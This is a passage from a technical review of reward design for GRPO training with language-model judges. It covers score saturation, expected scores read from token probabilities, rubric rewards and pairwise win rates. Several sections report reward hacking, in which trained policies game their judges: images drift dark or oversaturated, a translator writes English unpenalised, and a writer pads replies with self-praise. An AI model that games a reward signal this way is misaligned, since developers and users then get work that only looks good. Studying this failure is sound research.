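(Agreement is macro-F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect. Xie and colleagues fitted the probes for policy training separately, on fewer labels.)

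The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained the weakest policy. Even a 0.6B probe trained a better one, which scored 0.562, up from 0.232 before training. By step 800 the 8B probe was giving nearly every response full marks, while GPT-4o gave the policy only about half marks. The probe could give any decimal score, but its scores still bunched at the top. They weren't exactly tied, since their standard deviation was 0.0005. If the run used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, these tiny differences produced full-sized updates.

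Xie and colleagues suggest saturation only as a possible explanation, and their evidence for it is thin. They measured spread on eight groups per judge at a single checkpoint. The policy scores come from 100 prompts, and the 95% intervals for the policies trained with the two probes just overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the smaller probe and 0.432 to 0.575 for the larger). Spread also can't explain all the differences in policy scores, because the written verdicts varied three times as much as the 1.7B probe's rewards but produced a policy with a lower score.

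*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model with a rubric reward on virtual try-on, in which the model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a given garment. GPT-5-mini wrote a pass/fail rubric for each case and graded a group of 12 images against it. The reward peaked early, around iteration 40, when the images failed 3% of the rubric items. By iteration 60, they failed 15%.

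A separate, severity-weighted error count by GPT-5 followed a similar course. It fell from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at iteration 40 and rose to 5.60 by iteration 60.

At a 3% failure rate, few verdicts separate one image from another. With a ten-item rubric, 12 images would produce 120 verdicts and fewer than four would be failures, so a few wrong verdicts could reorder the group. This may have contributed to the decline, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. Another reward, based on counting errors, also did worse after iteration 40, and Ikezogwo and colleagues describe both declines as consistent with reward overfitting. However, the images were failing more rubric items by iteration 60, so the proxy reward had fallen too, which isn't the standard pattern of overoptimization.

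Results from their error-counting reward suggest more directly that the spread of scores within a group matters. The reward averages five scores, including one for whether the person's face, hair and background stay unchanged. That score varied least within groups, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for garment transfer. It also had the smallest gain over the rubric reward, 0.6%.

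### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a finer scale, since the developer only has to change the judge's instructions, but it helps only if the judge uses the new grades between the old ones. Multiplying the old grades by ten has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which also grows tenfold.

If two responses differ in quality by 0.3 points, rounding their scores to whole numbers makes them tie about 70% of the time, while rounding to tenths always separates them. But if each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of two-thirds of a point, about what Hu and colleagues measured for CE-RM, the better response scores higher only about 63% of the time. This weak signal can add up over many prompts, but it is unreliable within any one group. A developer can also keep the coarse scale and compute an expected score by weighting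 each grade by the probability the judge assigns to it.

More detailed judging can also spread scores out without making them more informative. Ikezogwo and colleagues had the judge list every error in an image and computed the reward from the list. At iteration 40, the judge reported no errors in 24.5% of the images and as many as 26 in others. It gave different lists for nearly identical images, and the separate error count was 6.03 both before and after training.

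Dropping tied groups recovers no signal from them, but it lets the developer fill each batch with groups whose scores differ. At $q=0.99$ and eight responses per group, the judge must score about 104 responses for each usable group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that need less computation because they estimate a prompt's difficulty before sampling or reuse earlier groups with informative rewards. Filtering also selects for the judge's mistakes, because a group of equally good responses is kept only if the judge scored them inconsistently, such as 9, 9, 9 and 8.

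A developer can instead drop the middle-scoring responses from each group. Ikezogwo and colleagues kept the four best and four worst of every 12 images. Compared with keeping all 12, this lowered the error count from 5.27 to 5.20 when the garment appeared on a model, but raised it from 4.80 to 5.31 when it appeared in a flat product photograph.

Another approach is to add a known low score to the group. Yang and colleagues tested several versions on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the untrained policy had solved in all eight attempts. The main reward came from checking the final answer, without a judge. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

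| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two deliberately wrong responses per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Correct reasoning with a wrong final answer | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Two zeros added to the list of rewards | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three zeros added to the list of rewards | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
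| Added score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Added judge's score for the reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |

For the most successful version, Yang and colleagues instructed the policy to write two incorrect solutions and put them in a group with six correct ones. The correct responses then have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, the same as in the group that scored 9, 9, 9 and 8, but here the low marks are deserved. When Yang and colleagues instead made wrong responses by changing only the final answer of correct solutions, the group had the same kind of spread, but training penalised sound reasoning and the policy ended up worse than with plain GRPO.

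Adding zeros to the list of rewards gives the real responses a positive advantage without adding any responses. With eight correct responses and two zeros, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct response gets an advantage of 0.5. Training then makes all eight more likely but doesn't favor the better ones. On the 4B model, every number of zeros that Yang and colleagues tried did worse than plain GRPO.

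Deliberately wrong responses take up places in the group. The gain was also much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 24.97 to 25.63. Adding wrong responses may transfer poorly to tasks that need a judge. A judge can easily mark a sabotaged essay below a competent one, but that comparison doesn't teach the policy how to turn a competent essay into an excellent one.

More varied sampling can create differences in reward without deliberately introducing errors, though the evidence conflicts. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate half of each group of responses in the usual way. The other half start normally, but then each token is chosen with equal probability from the most likely candidates. These responses are sometimes wrong, which restores differences in reward. Trained this way on a standard mathematics dataset, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on the AIME 2025 competition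 problems, compared with 26.6% for plain GRPO.

Yang and colleagues tried the same method on their fully solved problems and found the reverse, with 10.7% against 27.4%. Liang and colleagues had instead trained on the full dataset, including problems that the policy didn't always solve, so their gains may depend partly on those problems.

A fixed rubric stops providing a useful reward signal once every response passes it, much as a fixed opponent does once the policy always wins. To prevent this, the developer can update the criteria during training. Ikezogwo and colleagues cite DR Tulu, which revises its rubrics as training proceeds to avoid generic criteria that responses satisfy trivially. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead draws new criteria from comparisons between responses.

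Renewing the rubric requires extra model calls and makes the average reward useless for tracking progress, because a 0.8 on this week's rubric may represent better work than a 0.9 on last week's. New criteria can also separate responses by something irrelevant. In the try-on experiments, Ikezogwo and colleagues had no ideal answer to guide the rubrics, and they found the criteria generic. Training on these criteria left more errors than training on a single overall score (5.60 compared with 5.37).

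## Reading a finer score from the judge's probabilities

A judge that prints an 8 has also given every other grade a probability. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the printed grade is normally the most likely one. A developer who can read these probabilities can compute an expected score, which is the sum of each score times its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\sum_k k\,p(k).$$

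Suppose the judge prints an 8 for two responses. For the first, it gave probabilities of 0.55 to the 8 and 0.45 to the 9, so the expected score is $0.55\times 8+0.45\times 9=8.45$. For the second, the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected score is 8.10, which is 0.35 points lower. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the most likely score can hide differences between two judgments. The expected score can also hide differences, since an even split between 7 and 9 gives the same 8 as complete certainty about an 8.

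The developer can calculate the expected score from a single call to the judge. If the judge writes only a grade, this score is the average that repeated sampling would approach, so the developer doesn't need those extra calls. If the judge writes reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, and different reasoning might have led to a different grade. To average over the reasoning as well, the developer still has to repeat the whole call.

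### What the probabilities add to the printed grade

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Four judges graded responses from 1 to 9, with or without first writing a short explanation. A judge earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. Wang and colleagues also tested formats in which the judge saw both responses. Across all judges, formats and test sets, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

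| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Expected score, with explanation | Most likely score, no explanation | Expected score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Almost all the gain came from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the better response had the higher expected score 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking ties on 17% of the pairs with 72% accuracy should add about 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 that GPT-4o gained. Where the most likely scores didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

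A finer printed scale did not bring the same improvement. When Wang and colleagues offered the judges 99 grades instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs, and Llama's still tied on 24%. The accuracy of the printed grades fell by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 points for Llama.

Having the judge write an explanation before grading removed much of the expected score's advantage over the most likely score. Averaged over the four judges, that advantage was 7.4 points without an explanation and 2.3 points with one. The explanation narrows the distribution of grades. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. Once the judge has written that a response misses the point, a low grade is nearly certain, and the probabilities no longer reflect any doubt about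 that criticism.

Dropping the explanation doesn't suit every format. The smaller judges relied heavily on reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench pairs. GPT-4o, however, did best when it named the better response with no explanation, reaching 90.5% on RewardBench.

Wang and colleagues tested off-the-shelf judges from 2024 with one prompt for each format, and judges trained to reason at length may behave differently. They also did not train a policy on any of the scores. The finer scores agreed better with human preferences on fixed responses, but the results don't show what happens when a policy optimises against them.

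### Judges trained to give usable probabilities

The formula works only if each grade is a single token. Many tokenizers split 3.8 into a 3, a decimal point and an 8. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* that the probability of the first token is then a poor guide to the score, because every number from 3.0 to 3.9 starts with a 3. If a judge gives 3.9 and 4.1 equal probability, its average score is 4.0, but the average of the first tokens, 3 and 4, is 3.5. A ten-point scale has a similar problem if the tokenizer splits 10 into a 1 and a 0, because the top and bottom grades then start with the same token.

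Under Expected Value Alignment, the judge writes a critique and then prints whole-number grades from 1 to 5. The developer takes the probabilities of those five tokens, rescales them to add up to one and computes the expected score. Training on whole grades alone would give the judge no reason to separate a response worth 3.6 from one worth 4.4, because both round to 4. Ji and colleagues therefore keep the annotators' decimal scores and add a penalty to the usual text-prediction loss:

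$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{E}[s_k]-t_k\big)^2.$$

Here $t_k$ is the annotators' score on criterion $k$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, set to 0.5. The judge grades three criteria: logic, clarity and whether a step applies to the current state of the proof.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 1,800 assessments of proof steps for Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and tested it on 400 others.

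| Judge | Squared error on logic | Correlation with annotators | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole grades, printed score | 0.485 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Scalar reward model | 0.312 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Expected Value Alignment | 0.334 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

The scalar model came slightly closer to the annotators' numbers, but it writes no critique. The judge trained on whole grades differs from the new one in both its training loss and how Ji and colleagues read its score, so we can't tell from the table how much the added penalty contributed. Ji and colleagues also found that sampling more varied critiques could change the grade probabilities. They avoided this by always taking the most likely critique, which makes the score repeatable but dependent on a single line of reasoning. They have not yet trained a policy with these scores.

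Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, apply the same idea to rubrics. Their judge marks each criterion true or false, and the criterion's score is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". The reward is a weighted average of these scores. (Xie and colleagues read one of their judges in nearly the same way, as the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".)

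Two responses can get different scores even if the judge's printed verdicts pass each on three of four equally weighted criteria. For example, the probabilities of "true" might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 for the first response, and 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.10 for the second. If "false" has the remaining probability each time, the scores are 0.55 and 0.33. The first response narrowly failed its last criterion, while the second failed it clearly and barely passed another.

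Jiang and colleagues tested whether such differences point to the better response, using pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks. On InfoBench, the printed verdicts tied on 140 of 488 pairs, and the probabilities resolved 98 of those ties correctly. On IFBench, they resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly, hardly more than the 67 that a control with random probabilities got right. If a tie counts as half right, using the probabilities raises overall accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6% on InfoBench but only from 70.4% to 70.9% on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the random control also got wrong about half of the verdicts that had been right, but this comparison is weak because a developer who broke only the ties at random would leave those verdicts unchanged.

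They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RUBRIC-ARROW's scores. Its average on IFEval and AlpacaEval, which test how well a model carries out user requests, rose from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for training with a scalar reward model. They didn't train a policy on the same judge's printed verdicts, so the gain may come from the rubrics or from the judge's training, which rewards it for ordering human-labelled pairs correctly, much as IRPM does.

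### How a hundredth of a point becomes a full-sized update

Finer scores separate responses whether or not they differ in quality. Suppose four responses have expected scores of 8.91, 8.90, 8.92 and 8.89. They would tie if rounded to whole grades. The expected scores have a mean of 8.905 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so GRPO gives the responses advantages of 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34. Scores of 7, 6, 8 and 5 would produce the same advantages. With only two responses, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference, so scores of 8.91 and 8.90 produce the same advantages as scores of 9 and 2.

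*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a recommender system whose reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a group of eight contains an item that one person in 40 named, and the other lists earn nothing, that list gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One training run with these rewards diverged, but a different model trained normally once the method also controlled list length. The paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

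The problem grows as the responses become more alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The rewards in a group then have a variance of about $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, which the division always rescales to one. The share of that variance due to noise is

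$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

If quality has a standard deviation of one point and noise has one of 0.1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.05 points, noise accounts for 80%, but the updates are as large as before. *RAGEN-2* (2026) contains a related proof that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

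Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* support this account. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the decimal scores of a scalar reward model, with and without the division. Leaving out the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, where a program supplied error-free rewards of 0 or 1, leaving it out made little difference.

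Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the magnified gaps an "illusory advantage". They trained image generators on pointwise scores that were close together within each group. The scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another. They argue that capping the advantages would only slow the damage, because the policy would still be trained on unreliable differences.

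Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages of the four responses near 8.9 shrink to between −0.015 and 0.015, but rare successes on hard prompts also get less weight. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also keeps advantages small in near-tied groups. A developer can instead add a constant to each group's standard deviation, about as large as the judge's noise on repeated calls. With a constant of 0.1, the largest advantage in the group near 8.9 falls from 1.34 to 0.13, while the advantages in the group that scored 7, 6, 8 and 5 keep more than 90% of their size.

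### Confidence in a verdict and the size of a difference

The probabilities can be misleading if the judge is too sure or not sure enough. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the responses it gives a 0.8 chance of being correct are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, based a reward for mathematics on this property. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and a special output layer that returns the probability that a final answer is correct. It writes no reasoning and uses no reference answer. They present the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, average the two results and adjust the average with a formula fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

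For comparison, they used the ordinary next-token probabilities of the model their judge is based on, with the same prompt, and adjusted them in the same way. The fitted formula lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.71 for their judge and to 0.55 for the ordinary next-token probabilities. But this kind of formula can't correct a wrong ranking, because it keeps the responses in the same order.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each reward and checked all 25,600 responses from each run against the answer key. The calibration error (the average gap between the judge's probability and the actual share of correct answers) was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the ordinary readout. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems changed as follows.

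| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary probability readout | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary readout is within the margin of error, so better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups, all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong. An answer key would give every response in such a group the same reward, so the group would produce no update. A judge that returns probabilities still gives the responses slightly different rewards, even though they are all equally correct or incorrect. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences stayed small.

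Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and 0.09 to 0.13 below it with the ordinary readout. Since neither judge's average reward was too high, the experiment can't show that calibration prevents hacking. A hundred steps may also be too few for a small policy to find the weaknesses of a much larger judge. In a shorter run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. The test used one run per reward, one policy and one subject, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge.

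Confidence is a sensible reward in mathematics because a final answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 on average. But most qualities of an essay or a letter come in degrees, and a judge can be very sure of a very small difference. If two letters differ only in a corrected spelling mistake, the judge might be 99% sure which is better. If one proof is sound and another is worthless, it might be only 70% sure which is which, because it can't follow one of the steps. When the reward is the probability of being better, the letter with the corrected spelling gets a higher reward than the sound proof.

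Rubric scores based on probabilities have the same limitation. A summary that states the main finding adequately and one that explains it superbly can both score almost 1 on the criterion "states the main finding", because the judge is highly confident that both meet it. An expected score on a graded scale is better here because the grades express how good a response is. But a probability of 0.45 for a score of 9 may mean either that the response is nearly a 9 or that the judge is uncertain whether its argument holds.

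The Bradley–Terry model treats confidence and the size of a difference as the same thing. It converts a 99% chance of winning into a gap of 4.6 points and a 70% chance into a gap of 0.85. A reward model fitted to such preferences would therefore assign the corrected spelling mistake a reward gap more than five times as large as the gap between a sound proof and a worthless one.

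## The case for comparing responses to the same prompt with one another

A judge that would give two responses both a 9 may still pick out the better one when it reads them together. Comparisons therefore give GRPO differences to learn from without relying on a scale with a limited number of grades. They are needed more as training goes on, because *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed scorer's scores bunch into a narrower range as the policy improves.

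### How verdicts become rewards

The most thorough method compares every response with every sibling and rewards each response with its win rate. In a group of $G$ responses, the win rate of response $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A response that beats five of its seven siblings earns 5/7, or 0.71.

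A method that takes less compute is to pick one response to the prompt at random as a pivot and compare the others with it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a response +1 if it beats the pivot and −1 if it doesn't, and uses these numbers directly as advantages. But if the pivot is the third best of four responses, the best two both get +1, so the policy can't learn which of them is better.

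The result also depends on the pivot's quality, since few responses beat a very strong one. Jia and colleagues therefore discard prompts whose verdicts are too one-sided. In their groups of 16, between 4 and 12 responses must beat the pivot. If a judge ranked all 16 responses consistently, only nine of the 16 possible pivots would meet this condition, so the filter would discard about 44% of groups.

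The judge can also read the whole group at once. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained such a judge for machine translation. In a single call, it writes an analysis of all the candidate translations, ranks them and gives each a score that follows the ranking.

| Method | Calls for $G$ responses | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 | 120 |
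| Every pair, both orders | $G(G-1)$ | 12 | 56 | 240 |
| Pivot, one order | $G-1$ | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Pivot, both orders | $2(G-1)$ | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Whole group at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single call is long, and the judge's accuracy may fall when the group is much larger than those it was trained on. GRRM was trained on groups of two to four translations. Yang and colleagues reply that small groups are enough for GRPO if the developer uses more prompts per batch.

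Developers have the judge read each pair in both orders because many judges favour a response for its position. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. Suppose a judge with this bias compares eight equally good responses and always reads the lower-numbered one first. Response 1 then wins an average of 4.2 of its seven comparisons and response 8 wins 2.8, so training favours response 1 because of its number. Running each pair in both orders cancels the bias but doubles the number of judge calls. Shuffling the order requires no extra calls, but it only turns the bias into noise. When the judge reads the whole group at once, a developer can try only a few orders, because eight responses can be arranged in 40,320 ways.

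### Why a strict ranking always has the same spread

Suppose a judge compares every pair among four responses and its verdicts form a strict ranking, so the responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages would be the same if the four responses were a sound proof, a proof with a gap, a wrong proof and a blank response, or if they were four sound proofs that differ only in punctuation.

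Supporters say the main strength of comparisons is that the training signal never saturates. If a pointwise judge gives four responses a 10, there is nothing to learn from the scores, but a judge that has to pick a winner from each pair always separates at least some of the responses. Even if it picked winners at random, the four win rates couldn't all be equal, because each response is in three comparisons and would have to win exactly one and a half of them.

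For the same reason, the developer can never tell from the reward when to stop training. Once the responses to a prompt are equally good, their ranking reflects chance or the judge's biases, but the policy still gets full-sized updates. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrinks the updates when scores are nearly tied, but not with rankings, because every strict ranking of four responses has the same standard deviation.

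The developer can try to let the judge report small differences. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) award two points for a clear win and one for a narrow win. If every win in a group is narrow, all the rewards are half as large, but dividing by the standard deviation would restore them to full size. The judge could also declare ties, though the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely did so when two responses were equally good. Judging each pair in both orders catches some of these missed ties, because a judge that picks whichever response comes first gives each response half a win.

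A strict ranking also limits how strongly any one response can pull on the policy. The largest possible advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}},$$

which is 1.53 in a group of eight and stays below 1.73 in a group of any size. With pointwise scores, a single outlier among eight responses can have an advantage of 2.65. The limit is useful when the outlier has found a flaw in the judge, but it holds training back when the outlier is a real improvement.

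### Win rates in image training

Wang and colleagues developed Pref-GRPO to stop image generators from being optimized for tiny score differences, a problem in pointwise training called "illusory advantage". They trained an open image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. In the pointwise runs, a reward model such as HPSv2 or UnifiedReward scored each image. In Pref-GRPO, a judge called UnifiedReward-Think compared the images in pairs, and each image's win rate was its reward.

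| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench and GenEval test how well an image matches its prompt. Wang and colleagues created UniGenBench and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade the images. The last two columns show image-quality measures that no run trained on.

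The run with win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores is an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to find out what it contributes, in this case the reward calculation. UnifiedReward still scored one image at a time, but each image's reward was now the share of other images for the same prompt that scored lower. Wang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the drift toward dark pictures, and they conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor.

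The conversion to win rates plays a smaller role in the benchmark results. Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, and the conversion accounts for 0.70 of those points. On GenEval, it accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points. The rest came with a different judge that saw two images at once, and the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of showing the images side by side.

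Illusory advantage also doesn't fully explain why converting scores to win rates helped. GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation, just as it does scores, so the advantages have a standard deviation of one either way. If the scores are evenly spaced, such as 8.89, 8.90, 8.91 and 8.92, they already produce the same advantages as a strict ranking, so the conversion changes nothing.

Replacing scores with win rates changes the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. Suppose four images score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.30, and the last scores highest only because it is darker. The pointwise advantages are −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73. With win rates, they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training now favours the dark image less strongly and also favours the image that scored 3.12. But the dark image still ranks first, so win rates may slow the exploitation of this bias without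 preventing it.

It's unclear whether Pref-GRPO stopped reward hacking or only delayed it. Images from the HPSv2 run collapsed at around step 160, while those from Pref-GRPO kept the original look of FLUX.1-dev. Wang and colleagues say only that their method alleviates hacking, and they support this with sample images and benchmark scores, not a count of hacked images over a much longer run. Still, slower training doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the ablation run reached a higher UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the run that trained on that score directly (3.14).

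Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92. The method therefore tolerates random errors, which tend to average out over many comparisons. They didn't test a consistent bias, which a policy can learn to exploit.

The judge's servers ran the comparisons in parallel, so judging time increased proportionally less than the number of requests. With eight images per prompt, pairwise judging took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for pointwise scoring. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The number of requests is consistent with judging each pair only once, which would leave any position bias uncorrected.

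### Ranking a whole group of translations

GRRM gives a cleaner test of how much seeing several responses helps a judge. Yang and colleagues had the same large models judge translations one at a time and as a group, then measured how often the models ranked pairs correctly. Averaged over six test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy rose from 56.2% when it scored each translation alone to 70.1% when it judged them as a group. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 51.7% to 67.7%.

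The gap was largest on sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each pair consisted of an expert's translation and a weaker model's best attempt. Gemini identified the expert's translation 51.3% of the time when it scored the two translations separately and 88.9% of the time when it compared them directly.

The accuracy measure counts a tie as an error unless the true ranking is also a tie. Yang and colleagues found that pointwise judges often gave the top score to translations of very different quality. In GRPO, a tie only removes the distinction between the tied responses, while a reversed ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The accuracy figures therefore overstate the harm that tied scores do in training.

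Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate, using GRPO with several different rewards. The scores below come from gpt-oss-120b, which graded the resulting translations with access to a human reference translation.

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
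| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policy trained with the pointwise judge tended to write in English even when the prompt asked for another language, and the judge failed to penalise it. Yang and colleagues argue that plausible errors are easier to see beside a better translation. Here, a response in the right language could make the wrong language easier to notice, but not if every response being compared is in English.

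The experiment doesn't show that pointwise scoring caused the collapse. The two judges learned from different labels, because Gemini scored translations separately for one and in groups for the other. CometKiwi, an existing quality model, also scores each translation on its own and without a reference translation, yet training with it improved all three results. A simple program that checks the language of each response might have prevented the collapse.

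### A random sibling as the opponent

The strongest result for random pivots comes from creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base with a pairwise judge and compared the result with the same base model trained by GRPO on a scalar reward model. They scored both trained models with a separate reward model that agreed closely with human ratings. The score rose from 1.23 before training to 3.84 with the pairwise judge and 2.83 with the scalar reward model.

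Training with the pairwise judge produced the better policy, although the judge was less accurate on a fixed test set of creative-text pairs. It agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model, which had much more training data.

The scalar model seems to have been easier to exploit. The policy trained on it wrote responses that were about 45% longer, with seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Some of its output turned into gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the policy trained on comparisons.

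Besides changing the judging format between the two runs, Jia and colleagues changed the judge, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and discarded groups with one-sided verdicts. When they started from a model that had already learned from example texts, the gap was much smaller, at 3.93 against 3.69. Human raters preferred the pairwise-trained policy on 28 prompts and the scalar-trained one on 18, a split that chance could easily produce, and found no clear difference on 120.

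Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier training step as the opponent. They rejected the idea because the policy would soon surpass that response, whereas new responses sampled for the same prompt improve along with the policy.

### What comparisons leave out

Opponents from the same group improve with the policy, so the average win rate stays at one half and can't show progress. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the best translation in a bad group still gets a high relative score.

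Much of this objection applies to GRPO in general, because GRPO also discards a group's overall level when the scores are pointwise. A developer can track progress with a separate measure, as Jia and colleagues did, but this takes extra judge calls, whereas a developer using a pointwise judge can track its average score without them.

Knowing the level of quality can also help a developer decide what to train next. Suppose two responses score 9 and 10 on fluency, and 3 and 4 on following the user's instructions. The difference is one point on both criteria, but only instruction following has much room for improvement.

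Huang and colleagues address this by having the judge give each response in a pair a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. They estimate how close each criterion is to its ceiling by averaging these scores over the group, with more weight on the responses that won more comparisons. Dividing the average for criterion $k$ by 10 gives its saturation $P_k$. The new weight is proportional to

$$w_k\,(1-P_k)^2,$$

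where $w_k$ is the original weight. (The full formula adds a small constant to $1-P_k$.) If fluency is at 0.9 and following instructions at 0.5, equal original weights become about 0.04 and 0.96. A response that scores 10 on fluency and 4 on following instructions would have beaten one that scores 8 and 5, but with the new weights it loses.

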